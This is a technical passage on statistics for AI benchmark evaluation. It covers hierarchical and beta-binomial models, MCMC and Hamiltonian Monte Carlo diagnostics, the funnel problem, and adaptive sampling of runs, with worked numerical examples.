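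The item difficulties are useful in themselves. NIST estimated them from the results of 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for these models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels predicted very little. Questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had almost the same median difficulty, and the undergraduate group had the widest spread. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Estimated difficulties can also help evaluators find questions that may be faulty.

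The same GLMMs separated variation between items from variation between runs of the same item. NIST used this to find that systems with similar averages on the table and logic tasks of BIG-Bench Hard differed in how their scores varied. A plain average estimates neither kind of variation. The simple variance estimates of B and W can also separate the two, but only for one system and one set of items at a time, while a GLMM can use data from all 22 models together.

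### Separating an AI model from its scaffold

Agent leaderboards add another source of variation, because each result depends on both an AI model and its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted Bayesian mixed models to 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. They call the reliability of a ranking the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For AI models it is

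σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_e²/(n_T × n_S)).

Here σ_M² is the variance between AI models, and σ_MT² and σ_MS² reflect that some models do better on particular tasks or with particular scaffolds, respectively. σ_e² is the remaining variance, and n_T and n_S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Like the shrinkage weight, the formula divides the variance of interest by the sum of that variance and noise.

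Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_T. If σ_M² and σ_MS² are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Hardy and colleagues found such a ceiling on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web browsing tasks, where unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, this reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, while the reliability of ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold was at least 0.935. A standard error based on tasks alone doesn't account for how a ranking of models might change with another scaffold.

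These estimates are uncertain because no benchmark in the dataset had more than three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on Online-Mind2Web. Their estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

Hardy and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchical model predicted new results better than a plain average did. They fitted one model to all nine benchmarks and compared its estimates of each AI model's ability with scores on four other agent benchmarks. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the plain average of the nine benchmarks. This is direct evidence for the hierarchical approach, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 AI models and the two methods' intervals overlapped on all four benchmarks.

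### Tasks that always pass or always fail

A binomial distribution describes the number of successes in independent runs with the same success probability. Agent results often vary far more than they would under this distribution, which statisticians call over-dispersion. If every item had a success probability of 0.5, only about 2 items in 1,000 would have the same result on all ten runs, but agents frequently pass every run of an item or fail every run.

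A beta-binomial model allows for this by drawing a separate success probability from a beta distribution for each item, or for each combination of system and item. The number of passes in m runs then has variance

m × μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(a + b + 1),

where a and b are the parameters of the beta distribution and μ = a/(a + b) is its mean. *On variable selection in joint modeling of mean and dispersion* (2021) gives this formula in a general statistical setting. The part in front of the brackets is the binomial variance. When each item has its own probability, ρ equals the intraclass correlation B/(B + W).

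With a = b = 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and ρ is 0.71. The standard deviation of the number of passes in ten runs is 4.3, compared with 1.6 under the binomial. About 31% of items pass all ten runs, and another 31% fail all ten. A beta distribution is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1, whenever both parameters are below 1. Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to their repeated coding runs and found parameters far below 1 throughout.

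Regressions usually set a = pφ and b = (1 − p)φ. The system and item effects determine the expected probability p, and the concentration φ controls how closely the actual probabilities cluster around p. A small φ allows an agent to fail every run of an item even when its expected probability of passing is one half.

Several studies have found that this extra parameter improves the fit. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added it to a hierarchical Rasch model and reported a marked improvement on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, compared four models by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method scores a model by the log probability it gives each observation after being fitted to the others. The Rasch beta-binomial scored 155 points higher than the Rasch binomial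 on this log scale (standard error 21.4). Adding item discrimination to the beta-binomial made no clear difference (5.6 points worse, standard error 6.3), but adding it to the binomial raised the score by about 45 points, perhaps because the discrimination parameters absorbed some of the over-dispersion.

### The GAIA study

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the whole approach on the agent benchmark GAIA. They examined how reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a system reasons before it answers, affects success at each level of difficulty. The data covered 165 tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs planned for each task. They tested o1 and o3-mini at settings from no reasoning to high, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without reasoning.

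The 11,650 observations were unevenly distributed: 4,632 for o1, 4,664 for o3-mini, 1,565 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 789 for GPT-4.5-preview. Most tasks had success rates close to 0 or 1. The researchers fitted three models:

- a beta-binomial model with effects for system, difficulty level, task and reasoning effort;
- a binomial model with the same effects;
- a "null" binomial model without reasoning effort.

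The study compared the models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). For each observation, WAIC takes the log of its average probability over the posterior and subtracts the variance of its log probability over the posterior as a penalty. This penalty is larger for more flexible models. The sum over all observations approximates leave-one-out cross-validation. On the scale used in the study, values closer to zero are better. Some software multiplies the result by −2, so lower is better.

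The beta-binomial model had the best WAIC. All three models included task effects, so even the binomial ones could represent differences in task difficulty. The beta-binomial model could also represent combinations of system, task and setting that departed from the general pattern. Its advantage over the binomial model may be partly due to the priors, which favoured small differences between tasks.

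Luettgau and colleagues also take the WAIC comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the best model includes reasoning effort and uses a beta-binomial distribution, and the null model does neither. A beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have been a cleaner comparison.

The estimated effects are better evidence. For o3-mini, more reasoning raised the success rate at every difficulty level, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. For o1, it helped on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. The researchers conclude that high reasoning effort may be worth its cost for o3-mini, especially on hard tasks, but less so for o1. The estimated effects for the other two systems were near zero, but each system was tested at only one setting, so those estimates come from the prior and provide no evidence about whether reasoning would help.

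In the model, each step up in reasoning effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. If each of three steps added 0.4, a task with a 50% success rate would rise to 77%, while one with a 5% rate would rise only to 15%. An analyst can describe the effect with one number per system and difficulty level, as long as the steps are about equal.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet. Here too, the researchers used cross-validation to choose among models with and without partial pooling across five laboratory tasks. They chose a hierarchical model that also included each participant's skill.

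### Thresholds and predictions

Safety frameworks often attach consequences to a capability threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if the threshold is a 25% success rate, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. A posterior gives the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold, so a developer can decide in advance how high that probability must be before it acts.

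Suppose a success rate above 50% in either of the two families from earlier would trigger extra safeguards. With the Beta(1.83, 5.5) prior, the probability that the rate is above 50% is about 30% for the family with 3 passes in 4 and about 99% for the one with 30 in 40. This probability can be calculated from any posterior, with or without a hierarchical model. With a uniform prior that ignores the other families, it is 81% for the smaller family. The decision could therefore depend on whether the other families are a good guide to the smaller one.

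The model can also predict performance on new items. A program draws an item effect from the fitted normal distribution, adds it to the system's level and converts the total to a probability. The average over many draws estimates generalized accuracy, which is not the same as the probability of passing an item of average difficulty. With a level of 1 and an item standard deviation of 2, the system has a 73% chance of passing an average item but passes about 65% of new items. If the new items come from new families, the program must also draw family effects.

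Some predictions are about further runs of the same kind of item. If an agent must work every time, for example, the relevant figure may be its chance of passing 60 runs in a row. A simple estimate raises each item's observed pass rate to the power of 60 and averages the results. But an agent with a true success probability of 0.95 on an item will pass all of its first five runs 77% of the time. The estimate for that item is then 100%, while the true chance of passing 60 in a row is about 5%.

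In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted a beta distribution, or a mixture of up to four, to the success probabilities of all items. Their model is hierarchical, but they fitted it by maximum likelihood, so it needed neither priors nor MCMC. From five runs per item, they predicted the chance of passing 60 runs in a row and the chance of passing at least once in k attempts, the latter averaged over k from 1 to 60. They checked the predictions against estimates from 80 runs. On 3,600 science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 points with the simple method to 1.4. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, with far fewer items, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points and from 14.8 to 6.6.

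The fitted distribution's advantage depended on predicting beyond the data. When there were at least as many runs as the measure required, an unbiased formula that counts combinations of runs was more accurate on all the datasets, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in such cases.

### The assumptions behind the model

Partial pooling assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, an analyst has no reason to expect one family to be harder than another. If a benchmark builder deliberately made one family much harder, pulling its estimate towards the average would bias it. An analyst can often fix this by adding the known difference to the model, as the GAIA study did with difficulty levels. The families then need to be exchangeable only within each level.

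Hierarchical models can also use groups that aren't labelled in advance. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray argue that test prompts are often not independent, because many are variations on the same idea. They group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of the text) and fit a hierarchical model to the groups. This reduced the mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks that test resistance to attacks.

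AI evaluations can have too few systems to fit an IRT model well. Human exams usually have thousands of test takers, whose abilities may well follow a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe that AI benchmarks have fewer systems and far more items, and the systems' abilities may be skewed or clustered. With a dozen systems, each item's difficulty is estimated from only a dozen sets of results, and adding a discrimination parameter for every item makes the model much more flexible.

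Missing comparisons are another problem. If two separate groups of systems attempted entirely different items, the results can't show whether one group was stronger or had easier items. The model will still rank all the systems, but it will rely on its priors to compare the two groups. Hardy and colleagues warn that hierarchical priors cannot replace the missing comparisons, and they check whether shared AI models and scaffolds connect their benchmarks.

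Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that priors are subjective. They reply that priors are written down where other researchers can challenge them, and that analysts usually know enough to rule out a uniform prior. NIST similarly argues that GLMMs require more assumptions than a simple average, but also provide ways to check some of them against the data.

The prior on the spread between groups deserves the most scrutiny. In the example with an average of 0.25, the same results lead to very different estimates depending on the standard deviation between families:

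| Standard deviation between families | Estimate for 3 of 4 | Estimate for 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Results from fifty families would show fairly clearly which row applies, but results from only three would be compatible with every row, and the estimate for the smallest family would depend mainly on the prior.

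## When MCMC is needed, how it works and what its diagnostics show

A full Bayesian analysis averages the small family's estimate over all possible values of the standard deviation between families, instead of picking one. Each value is weighted by its posterior probability. This average is an integral that has no closed-form solution for most hierarchical models, so Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates it by random sampling.

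### Why there is no closed formula

Bayes' rule divides by a constant so that the total probability is 1. This constant is easy to compute for a single proportion with a Beta prior, because the posterior is also a Beta distribution. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions.

The hierarchical model of a whole evaluation uses normal distributions on the log-odds scale, and multiplying a normal prior by a binomial likelihood does not give a standard distribution. The normalizing constant then has to be computed as an integral over all the unknowns. The earlier example with 10 systems, 10 families and 100 items had 124 unknowns, so a grid with ten values per unknown would have 10¹²⁴ points.

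MCMC works without computing the posterior's normalizing constant. It produces a chain of values, called draws, that fall in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and the middle 95% form a credible interval. The share of draws above 0.25 estimates the probability that a success rate exceeds 25%. According to *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012), Metropolis and colleagues introduced the method in 1953 to simulate a system of idealized molecules.

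### The Metropolis rule by hand

Take the system that passed an item seven times in ten, with a uniform prior on its success probability p. The posterior is proportional to f(p) = p⁷(1 − p)³. The Metropolis algorithm starts at any value of p and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new value by a random step, with steps up and down equally likely.
2. Divide f at the proposed value by f at the current value. The unknown constant would appear in both, so it cancels.
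3. If the ratio is at least 1, move. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and record the current value again.

Suppose the chain is at 0.5, where f is 0.00098, and the proposal is 0.7, where f is 0.00222. The ratio is 2.28, so the chain moves. If the next proposal is 0.9, where f is 0.00048, the ratio is 0.215. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves the chain only if the number is below 0.215.

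This rule produces the right proportions because moves in the two directions balance. The chain accepts every proposed move from 0.9 to 0.7 but only 21.5% of proposed moves from 0.7 to 0.9. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent only if the chain spends 21.5% as much time near 0.9 as near 0.7, which matches the ratio of the posterior densities.

The exact posterior in this case is Beta(8,4), so the chain can be checked against it. The draws of a long chain should have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and about 89% should be above 0.5.

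### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

Random steps work well with one unknown but badly with 124. A large step in a random direction almost always ends somewhere improbable, and small steps take a very long time to cover the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted.

Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, explain the method with a ball in a frictionless bowl. The height of the bowl is U, the negative logarithm of the posterior, so the most probable values are at the bottom. In each iteration, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while and proposes the point where it ends up. A computer has to approximate the path in short steps. With position x, momentum q and step size ε, one "leapfrog" step consists of three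 updates:

- q ← q − (ε/2) × U′(x)
- x ← x + ε × q
- q ← q − (ε/2) × U′(x)

A real ball's total energy, U(x) + q²/2, would stay exactly constant. Approximation error can change it, so the algorithm accepts the endpoint with probability exp(−increase in energy), or always if the energy falls.

The 7-in-10 example shows one such step. If x is the log-odds, the change of scale makes the posterior proportional to p⁸(1 − p)⁴, and U′(x) is 12p − 8. The step starts at p = 0.5, where x is 0, with a momentum of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The first update raises the momentum to 1.5, the second moves x to 0.75, where p is 0.68, and the third lowers the momentum to 1.46. The energy has fallen from 8.82 to 8.71, so the algorithm accepts the move.

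The step size needs tuning because longer steps can lower the acceptance rate, while shorter steps need more computation for the same path. For a bell-shaped posterior and a path of length 10, Mukherjee and Vats found acceptance rates of 99.95% with steps of 0.1, 92% with steps of 1 and 0.4% with steps of 10. Users usually aim for a rate between 65% and 85%.

A short path makes HMC behave like a random walk, but a long one can return to its start. On a standard bell curve, a path of length 2π ends where it began. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011) introduced NUTS, a version of HMC that sets the path length automatically. NUTS extends the path until it begins to turn back on itself, then selects a point along it.

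In a test on a hierarchical model in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013), HMC was at least ten times as efficient as two older algorithms, random-walk Metropolis and the Gibbs sampler, which updates the unknowns in turn. HMC's advantage grew with the number of unknowns.

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, uses NUTS through NumPyro, a Python library for Bayesian models. By default, Luettgau and colleagues run four chains in parallel, each with 2,000 warm-up draws, which they discard, followed by 2,000 to 4,000 draws for inference. NUTS adjusts the step size and the relative scale of the unknowns during warm-up and then fixes both, as Stan's *mcmc config* page explains for Stan, another widely used program.

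### Diagnostics and the failures they detect

MCMC is guaranteed to reach the right distribution only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that results from a finite number of draws can be almost arbitrarily bad. Analysts therefore run several chains from different starting points and check them in several ways.

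**R-hat** detects chains that disagree. For N draws per chain, it is

R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + s²_between/s²_within ),

where s²_between is the variance of the chain means and s²_within is the average variance inside a chain. Current software first splits each chain in half, so that R-hat also detects a chain that is still drifting. If all chains sample the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1.

Two-parameter item response models show why several chains are necessary. Reversing the signs of all abilities, difficulties and discriminations leaves every predicted success probability unchanged. Unless the prior rules out negative discriminations, one chain can therefore converge to a solution that gives the strongest systems the lowest abilities, while another converges to the correct ordering. Each chain then looks stable by itself, but R-hat across the chains is far above 1.

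Analysts long accepted values of R-hat up to 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues recommend a limit of 1.01. In their simulations, the old limit detected a shifted chain only if the shift was at least one posterior standard deviation, while the new limit detected a shift of a third of a standard deviation. They also changed the calculation, because the original version compares means and so misses a chain that has the right centre but explores too narrow a range. The new version also compares the draws' distances from the median, and it replaces raw values with ranks so that a few extreme draws can't hide a problem.

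**Effective sample size (ESS)** detects chains that move too slowly. Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones would. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart, then

ESS = number of draws/(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the correlations sum to 9 and the denominator is 19. The 4,000 draws are then equivalent to about 211 independent ones.

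ESS determines the Monte Carlo standard error, the random error in a posterior mean that comes from using a finite number of draws:

Monte Carlo standard error = posterior standard deviation/√ESS.

In the 7-in-10 example, an ESS of 400 gives a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.13/20, or about 0.7 percentage points. More draws reduce this error but do not narrow the credible interval, which depends on how many times the AI system attempted the item.

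The ends of an interval are usually harder to estimate than its middle, so Vehtari and colleagues define two kinds of effective sample size (ESS). Bulk ESS applies to the centre of the posterior, and tail ESS is the lower of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Tail ESS matters most when a safety decision depends on a small probability of exceeding a threshold.

**Divergences** are specific to HMC. They occur when the simulated path enters a region where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size. The approximation then becomes inaccurate, and the energy, which should stay nearly constant, changes drastically. Divergences suggest that the chains are missing part of the posterior, which would bias the estimates.

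**Trace plots** show the value of each draw in order. Healthy chains overlap in a dense, level band, which Luettgau and colleagues compare to a hairy caterpillar. In a short plot, it is easy to see when a chain drifts or gets stuck at one value, but plots of long chains are unreadable. Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots, which rank the draws from all chains together and show a histogram of the ranks for each chain. Each histogram should be flat.

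The HiBayES paper and the HiBayES software use different limits. The software's limits come from HiBayES's *Checkers* page:

| Diagnostic | Vehtari and colleagues | HiBayES paper | HiBayES software |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Below 1.01 | Close to 1, ideally 1.00 | Below 1.01 |
| ESS | Above 400 in total | At least 4,000 | Above 1,000, bulk and tail |
| Divergences | No numerical limit | Ideally 0 | 0 |

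Vehtari and colleagues' limits for R-hat and ESS are still in use, for example in a software manual from HEASARC, NASA's archive for high-energy astrophysics. An ESS of 400 makes the Monte Carlo error 5% of the posterior standard deviation, and an ESS of 4,000 reduces it to 1.6%. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty from the evaluation data, so the stricter ESS limits will seldom change a conclusion.

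For a hierarchical model, a limit of zero divergences is safer than a looser one, because even a few divergences can come from the region that determines how strongly the model pools. HEASARC's manual allows divergences in up to about 1% of iterations, and an example in HiBayES's *Getting Started* guide sets the limit at five.

### The funnel and the non-centred form

That region is where σ, the spread between groups, is small. In the usual, centred form of the model, the sampler draws the family effects, b ~ Normal(0, σ), directly. The effects can vary widely when σ is large, but they must all be close to zero when σ is close to zero. Plotted against σ, their plausible values form a funnel with a wide mouth and a narrow neck.

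A standard test case has an unknown y with a standard deviation of 3 and an unknown x with a standard deviation of exp(y/2). The standard deviation of x is about 20 when y is two standard deviations above its mean (the mouth of the funnel) and about 0.05 when y is two below (the neck). Steps sized for the mouth are therefore about 400 times too large for the neck, but a sampler using steps small enough for the neck would take far too long to cross the mouth. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) reports that Stan rarely produces draws from the neck when the model is written in this form.

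In an evaluation, chains that miss the neck overestimate how much families differ. The shrinkage weights are then too high, so the model pools too little. Its estimate for a family with a lucky 3 passes in 4 would stay too close to 75%.

The non-centred form avoids this by writing each family effect as b = σ × z, with z ~ Normal(0, 1). The statistical model is unchanged, but the sampler works with σ and z, and the prior for z has the same width whatever σ is. The code on HiBayES's *Statistical Models* page does this in one line by adding `sigma_group * z_group` to the overall mean.

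Vehtari and colleagues compared the two forms on the eight-schools dataset, which has one estimated effect and its standard error for each school. They ran four chains of 1,000 draws after warm-up. The centred form had many divergences, and its standard deviation between schools had a bulk ESS of 67 and a tail ESS of 82. The non-centred form had no divergences, and all its ESS values exceeded 400. Stan's *visual mcmc diagnostics* guide reports 124 divergences for the centred form on the same problem, even with a smaller step size.

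Running the chains longer does not reliably fix the problem. Vehtari and colleagues also ran the centred model for 400,000 iterations per chain, discarded half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS then looked fine, but the posterior mean was still more than three standard deviations from the non-centred estimate. All four chains had missed the neck in the same way, so their results agreed. Divergences and rank plots still revealed the problem.

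The centred form often works better than the non-centred form for a group with a lot of data, because the group's results determine its effect closely whatever σ is. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) notes that real models often include both groups with a lot of data and groups with little, which may call for a partly non-centred form. It also notes that models with enough data to favour the centred form often hardly need partial pooling.

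The HiBayES paper by Luettgau and colleagues uses both centred and non-centred forms. It describes its model for coding and reasoning as non-centred, but the equations use that form only for the overall mean and draw the two domain effects directly. This is unlikely to cause trouble because each domain has more than 1,000 items. The paper's model for two AI systems with several subdomains is non-centred throughout.

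### Alternatives to MCMC

A conjugate formula is enough for one proportion, or for many groups if the analyst fixes the prior in advance. If the groups share a beta distribution with unknown parameters, a grid or the importance sampling of Bowyer and colleagues is enough. Grids and importance sampling become impractical when systems, families and items all have their own effects.

Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable, can fit such models quickly, but it treats the fitted standard deviations as known. This makes little difference with fifty families, but a standard deviation estimated from only five can be badly wrong.

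Suppose the true rates of five families vary as much as the sampling noise in each raw rate, so the correct shrinkage weight is 0.5. With normally distributed rates, maximum likelihood estimates the variance between families as exactly zero in about 36% of evaluations, and all five families then get the same estimate. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for estimating the average from the same data, as dividing by n − 1 does in an ordinary variance, and reduces this figure to 26%. Penalized maximum likelihood adds a term that keeps the estimated variance away from zero, which amounts to a weak prior.

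A worked example for vitals, an R package for AI evaluation from the tidyverse project, fits the same data by maximum likelihood and by MCMC. Three AI systems attempted 25 programming questions three times each. The maximum likelihood estimate of Claude 4 Sonnet's advantage over GPT-4.1 was 0.548 on the log-odds scale, with a 90% interval from −0.09 to 1.18. MCMC, with ten chains of 10,000 iterations, gave 0.551, with an interval from −0.08 to 1.20. (The published tables use different baseline systems and one row is unlabeled, so the comparison requires reversing a sign.) With broad priors and 25 questions, MCMC added almost nothing to the estimate of the average difference between systems.

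The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. GLMM software often uses it to average over the group effects. It is enough when the posterior is nearly bell-shaped, which depends on the scale:

| Method, 7 passes in 10 with a uniform prior | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior, Beta(8,4) | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Laplace approximation, log-odds scale | 0.38 to 0.87 |
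| Laplace approximation, probability scale | 0.42 to 0.98 |

The last row is the same as the central limit interval for these data. If the posterior is funnel-shaped, the approximation does not work well on any scale.

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, usually normal, for the one closest to the posterior. This can be much faster than MCMC on very large datasets, and it is enough for a first comparison of many candidate models. Its most common version ignores correlations between the unknowns and tends to understate their uncertainty. *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that even a normal distribution that includes all the correlations fits a funnel poorly. The non-centred form helps here too.

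NIST's analysis of 22 language models used GLMMs, but its announcement does not name the fitting algorithm. It reports confidence intervals, which suggests maximum likelihood rather than MCMC. With that many models and benchmarks of this size, a likelihood method would be reasonable. The case for MCMC is strongest when a statistical model has several kinds of effect and only a few groups of one kind, so that uncertainty about how much those groups differ changes the results.

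### A correct computation of the wrong model

MCMC diagnostics test whether the draws represent the model's posterior. Simulation-based calibration tests the computation more thoroughly by repeating the analysis on data simulated from the model, but neither method tests whether the model suits the real data.

In the earlier example of 100 items with four runs each, half the items have a success probability of 0.95 and half 0.05. An analyst could use MCMC to fit a model that gives all 400 runs the same success probability. This model has one unknown and no funnel, so R-hat would be 1.00, ESS would be high and there would be no divergences. But the posterior standard deviation would be 2.5 percentage points, the same as the incorrect pooled formula gives, while the correct standard error for generalized accuracy is 4.6 points.

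## The case for adaptive sampling, and the bias it can introduce

The methods so far take the data as given, usually from a fixed plan such as four runs of each of 100 items. A fixed plan uses as many runs on an item that always passes as on one whose success rate is still unclear. Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to choose the next runs. The argument for it is that when a single agent run can cost tens of dollars, evaluators should choose the runs that reduce uncertainty most. But the choice of runs then depends partly on chance in the earlier results, which can bias an average that would be unbiased under a fixed plan.

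### Allocating runs across groups

Suppose a benchmark has two equally weighted groups of tasks. The system's success rate is 0.5 on every task in one group and 0.01 on every task in the other, and the evaluator can afford 100 runs. The overall score is the average of the two group rates, and its variance is

¼ × (σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and σ² is p(1 − p), here 0.25 and 0.0099. With 50 runs per group, the standard error is 3.6 points.

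Moving one run from the second group to the first lowers the first term by about σ₁²/n₁² and raises the second by about σ₂²/n₂². These two changes are equal at the best split, so each group should get runs in proportion to its σ (times its weight, if the weights differ). This is called Neyman allocation. Here σ is 0.5 for the first group and 0.0995 for the second, so the first gets 83 runs and the second gets 17. The standard error falls to 3.0 points, and an equal split would need about 145 runs to match it.

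The gain is this large only because the groups differ so much. If the pass rates were 0.5 and 0.2, Neyman allocation would save about 1% of the runs. The evaluator must still average the two group rates, because pooling all 100 runs would give a pass rate of about 42%, when the true average is 25.5%.

In practice σ is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a few pilot runs. Ten pilot runs in the rare group would contain no success 90% of the time. The estimated σ would then be zero, and the group would get no further runs. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group's pilot results prevents this. The rare group would then typically get about 36 of the 100 runs, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points.

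Neyman allocation is also only optimal for the overall average. It raises the standard error for the rare group from 1.4 to 2.4 points and lowers the chance of seeing even one success in that group from about 40% to 16%. If the rare group contains the dangerous tasks, a safety evaluator would want to move runs into it instead of away from it.

### Choosing the next run

An evaluator can also adjust the sampling after each run. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for a fixed set of items in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They mainly estimate how many items have a success probability above a threshold such as 0.9, because an average can hide unreliable behaviour. In their tests, GPT-5.4-nano passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in a single run, but repeated runs suggested that only about six had a success probability above 0.9.

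Each item has its own Beta prior, without partial pooling, so the method needs no MCMC. If g is the posterior probability that an item is above the threshold, the item contributes g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. This is largest when g is 0.5. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate g(1 − g) for every item.
2. Calculate what it would become after one more pass and after one more failure, and average the two according to how likely a pass is.
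3. Run the item with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update that item's Beta distribution with the result.

The greedy version uses the posterior mean as the chance of a pass. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses a random draw from the posterior instead, so it sometimes explores items the greedy version would skip.

With a threshold of 0.9 and uniform priors, the greedy calculation for three items looks like this:

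| Results so far | Probability of being above 0.9 | Variance now | Expected variance after one more run | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes in 5 | 0.47 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| No runs yet | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.008 |
| 0 passes in 5 | 0.000001 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The algorithm sensibly stops running the item that always fails, but it also runs the item with five passes a sixth time before trying the new one. In the GAIA experiment, the greedy version had tried only 67% of the questions after 27 runs, but all of them after 54.

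Kher and colleagues stored many runs of each item and replayed the algorithms on them, usually 1,000 times. The baseline cycled through the items in order. On GAIA and on 15 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the greedy version needed 43–44% fewer runs to reach the same error as the baseline. On GAIA, this meant about 8 runs per question instead of 14. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than greedy. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether a system refuses harmful requests, neither method saved any runs at a threshold of 0.95, because the system refused nearly every request nearly every time. At thresholds of 0.8 and below, the greedy version saved 54–84% of runs.

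These savings depend on how the researchers measured error. They compared each estimate with the posterior from all stored runs, and the agent benchmarks had only 20 runs per item. An algorithm that uses all 20 runs of an uncertain item therefore matches the reference for that item exactly, even if those runs were unrepresentative by chance. After ten runs per item, the greedy algorithm's error was 3.4 times smaller than the baseline's on GAIA and 3.0 times smaller on ALFWorld. When the researchers instead used a plain count of items whose observed pass rate was above the threshold as the reference, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. Kher and colleagues reply that this count is noisy with 20 runs per item. They say their savings show how quickly an evaluator reaches the answer that exhaustive sampling would give, which is a narrower claim than showing how quickly the evaluator reaches the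 true answer.

Comparisons between systems need an extra rule, because separate adaptive tests would run the two systems on different items. Kher and colleagues add up each item's expected reductions for the two systems and run both on the item with the largest total. In a simulation with 50 items and only 25 runs per system, this rule picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the baseline. Separate greedy tests picked it 92% of the time, but gave both systems the same number of runs on every item in only 6% of simulations.

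### Adaptive tests based on item response theory

Item response theory makes it possible to skip most items, because results on some items help predict results on others. In the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination a and pass probability p provides Fisher information of

a² × p(1 − p).

The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the items. An item provides the most information when the system has a 50% chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, such an item provides 0.25 units, while one with a 2% chance provides 0.02. An adaptive test therefore picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. A pass usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one.

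Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to track language models during training. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models, using MCMC. They then evaluated six models at 61 to 94 points in their training. To separate the effect of the scoring from that of the item choice, they also tried scoring random items by ability:

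| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank error is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score during training relative to its overall change. The item response model accounts for most of the improvement in rank error. At 500 items, choosing them adaptively adds almost nothing to that improvement but roughly halves the fluctuation. Neither measure tests whether the method's standard errors are right.

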